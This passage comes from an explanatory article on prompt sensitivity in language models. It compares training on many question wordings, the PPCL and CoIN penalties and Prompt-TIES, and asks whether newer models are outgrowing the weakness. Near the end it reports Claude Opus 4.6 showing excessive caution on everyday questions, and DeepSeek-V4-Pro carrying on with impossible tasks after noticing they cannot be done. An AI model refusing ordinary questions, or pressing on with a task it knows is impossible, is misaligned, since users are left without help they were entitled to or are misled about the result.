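They also tested two methods that add a penalty to the usual training error. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to two wordings of the same question. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the penalty is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*), where KL(*p*‖*m*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*)

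Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.5 in another. The divergence is about 0.10. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 in both wordings, the divergence is zero, even when the right answer is "no". The penalty depends only on whether the wordings agree, so the model has to learn which answer is correct from the usual training error.

CoIN works on the hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the model. It pulls together the states for one question in different wordings and pushes apart the states for different questions, including questions in the same template. For example, it would bring the couplet about pens closer to the plain version, but separate "three for £2" from "four for £2". If *s*⁺ is the similarity to the reworded question and each *s*⁻ is the similarity to a different question, the penalty is:

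−log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)) ]

The constant τ was 0.05, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the penalty. With two different questions for comparison, the penalty is 1.10 if all three similarities are 0.9. It falls to 0.24 if the similarities for the two different questions drop to 0.8.

Each cell in the next table gives the average score over all templates, then the score with the worst template.

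| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template only | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
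| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Training on many wordings raised every model's average accuracy. In three models it also raised accuracy with the worst template, most of all in the two small ones. In Llama3.1-8B, every method except CoIN lowered accuracy with the worst template.

Training on several templates also takes more steps than training on one. To check whether the extra steps explained the gains, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models five times over on a single template. Llama3.2-1B's score on its worst template rose only from 0.210 to 0.242, compared with 0.363 when it was trained on several templates one at a time, so most of the gain came from the variety of templates.

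Much of the sensitivity remained. Depending on the training method, the gap between the best and worst templates still amounted to 40–57% of performance.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the scoring. Sadrieh and Štefánik repeated the test by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to a list of possible answers, instead of having it write an answer. With one-at-a-time training, the worst-template accuracy of Llama3.2-1B rose only from 40.3% to 41.8%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B didn't rise at all. They prefer to score written answers, because people don't normally give a chatbot a list of possible answers to rank. But the contrast suggests that the training mostly taught the small models to answer in the expected form, and did much less to help them choose the right answer.

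### Why the penalties added little

CoIN and PPCL rarely beat the simpler methods, although each reduced the quantity it penalised in training. PPCL taught Llama3.2-1B to treat familiar templates alike, but this did not carry over to new tasks. On new questions of the kinds it had trained on, the model's divergence was 0.024 with PPCL, compared with 0.109 after training on one template. On unfamiliar tasks, PPCL did worse, with a divergence of 0.088 compared with 0.070.

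CoIN compares hidden states after the model has read both the question and the correct answer. At that point, it separated different questions very well. Most of this advantage was missing when the model had read only the question, as is the case when a user asks something.

As a remedy, Sadrieh's thesis applies the CoIN penalty at the end of the question. In the two small models, this increased the separation at that point from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both. But the average score hardly changed in Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points in Qwen3-0.6B, and the answers became no more consistent.

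This result counts against Liu and Chu's explanation that prompt sensitivity comes from models' failure to bring equivalent prompts closer together. The new penalty did bring them closer, relative to other questions, but the sensitivity remained. The result doesn't refute the explanation, because the penalty is only one way of changing hidden states and was tested on only two small models.

### Combining the changes from different wordings

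Sadrieh also looked for conflicts between wordings during training. When a batch contains a question in every template, each template gives its own change to each parameter, and ordinary training applies the average. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates gave changes in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the size of the changes. With five templates and random directions, the share of parameters with such a conflict would be higher, at 94%.

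Sadrieh developed a method called Prompt-TIES to deal with the conflicts. Suppose four wordings suggest changing a parameter by +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.01. The plain average is about +0.15. Prompt-TIES has three steps:

1. For each wording, it sets the smallest fifth of the changes to zero. Here, +0.01 becomes 0.
2. It adds up the remaining changes to choose a direction. The total is +0.6, so the parameter should increase.
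3. It averages only the changes in that direction, which gives (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = +0.4.

A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops a random fifth of the changes in the first step and enlarges the others to compensate.

Sadrieh measured the effect by calculating how much each question's score varied across templates. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the *q*(1 − *q*) term from the prompt part of the brittleness score. Sadrieh left out questions that a model failed in every template, because constant failure would otherwise count as stability.

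This measure can reveal sensitivity that comparing the templates' overall scores misses. Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly only in template A and question 2 only in template B. Both templates score 50%, yet whether the model answers each question correctly depends entirely on the wording. On average, 54% of the variation that Sadrieh found was of this kind. A model that guesses would also produce this pattern, which may be why the share was highest on some of the harder tasks.

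Both methods roughly halved the variation in the two small models. Qwen3-0.6B lost no accuracy, but Llama3.2-1B lost some. The advantage disappeared in the two larger models. Sadrieh suspects that the added weights used in training those models caused this, since changes to them may not combine parameter by parameter. The worst templates improved little in any model.

A model that answers more consistently can still give the same wrong answer every time. Sadrieh examined the six questions from one test on which a model with all-shuffled training varied its answers most. For four of them, the Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer in every template, but one of those answers was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for the all-shuffled model's inconsistency, almost any other model would have looked more consistent on them.

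The thesis recommends "all shuffled" as the best simple method for accuracy, while the joint paper by Sadrieh and Štefánik favours "one at a time" for the worst template. "All shuffled" had the higher average score in three of the four models in the thesis, but in only one in the joint paper. The differences between the two methods are mostly small and evidently depend on details of the training.

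### Do the gains reach other kinds of wording?

The 11 test sets used new templates as well as new tasks, so some of the gains carried over to wordings that the models had not trained on. But training on several templates had a larger advantage over training on one when the test templates were familiar, and adding more templates brought smaller and smaller improvements.

All the templates were tidy instructions written by people. Sadrieh acknowledges that the tests left out typos, and neither study included verse, dialect, altered riddles or misleading details. Most of the tasks had short answers, and no model had more than eight billion parameters. These experiments therefore don't show whether training on many wordings would help a leading chatbot with a riddle.

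### Is the weakness fading?

The best evidence that further training removes the weakness comes from hard tests on recent models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* distorted competition problems in ways that no ordinary user would, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of these distortions well. The models are unlikely to have seen the distorted versions in training, but the original problems are public, so a model that decoded enough of the text could have recognised a problem and reproduced a memorised answer. The prompts also explained how to undo each distortion.

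Newer models also did better overall on Malek and colleagues' easy versions of famous puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the Princeton team's altered riddles correctly even without reasoning. The strongest models no longer show the large drops in accuracy that GSM-Symbolic reported for models from 2024.

Newer versions also objected and stopped more often on SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' set of impossible requests. Claude's pass rate rose from 44.5% for Opus 4.6 to 54.8% for Opus 4.7, and GPT's rose from 41.2% for GPT-5.4 to 45.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT's modest gain is more reliable evidence because Opus 4.7 helped write and judge the questions.

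### Does it move elsewhere?

The same test also provides the best evidence that correcting a model's answer to one question does not remove the weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but it failed more than half of Wu and colleagues' requests, most of which also depend on an unstated condition. This resembles the drying-clothes example on a much larger scale.

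Newer models can also fail by carrying on with a task after noticing that it is impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed the problem in 47.6% of its replies, compared with 39.9% for the older DeepSeek R1, but passed only 14.4% of the time, compared with 23.8%. It did worse because it more often carried on after noticing. A model trained to be helpful may be more inclined to do this, but Wu and colleagues did not test how the two models' training differed.

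A corrected mistake can return when the rest of the prompt changes. An instruction that had fixed the car wash answer in a short prompt mostly stopped working when Jo put the instruction inside a long one. Training can also replace one mistake with its opposite, and Claude Opus 4.6's excessive caution on the paired everyday questions may be an example.

This evidence does not show how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues chose questions that strong models failed, so the failure rate on those questions could be high even if the rate on everyday questions is falling.

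A better test would use new questions every few months, written by the same method and not tried on any model beforehand. Testers would give each set to old and new models, with reasoning on and off. If the weakness is fading, newer models should outperform older ones by about as much on the new questions as on the well-known ones. Their lead should be much smaller on the new questions if training mostly improves answers to published questions.
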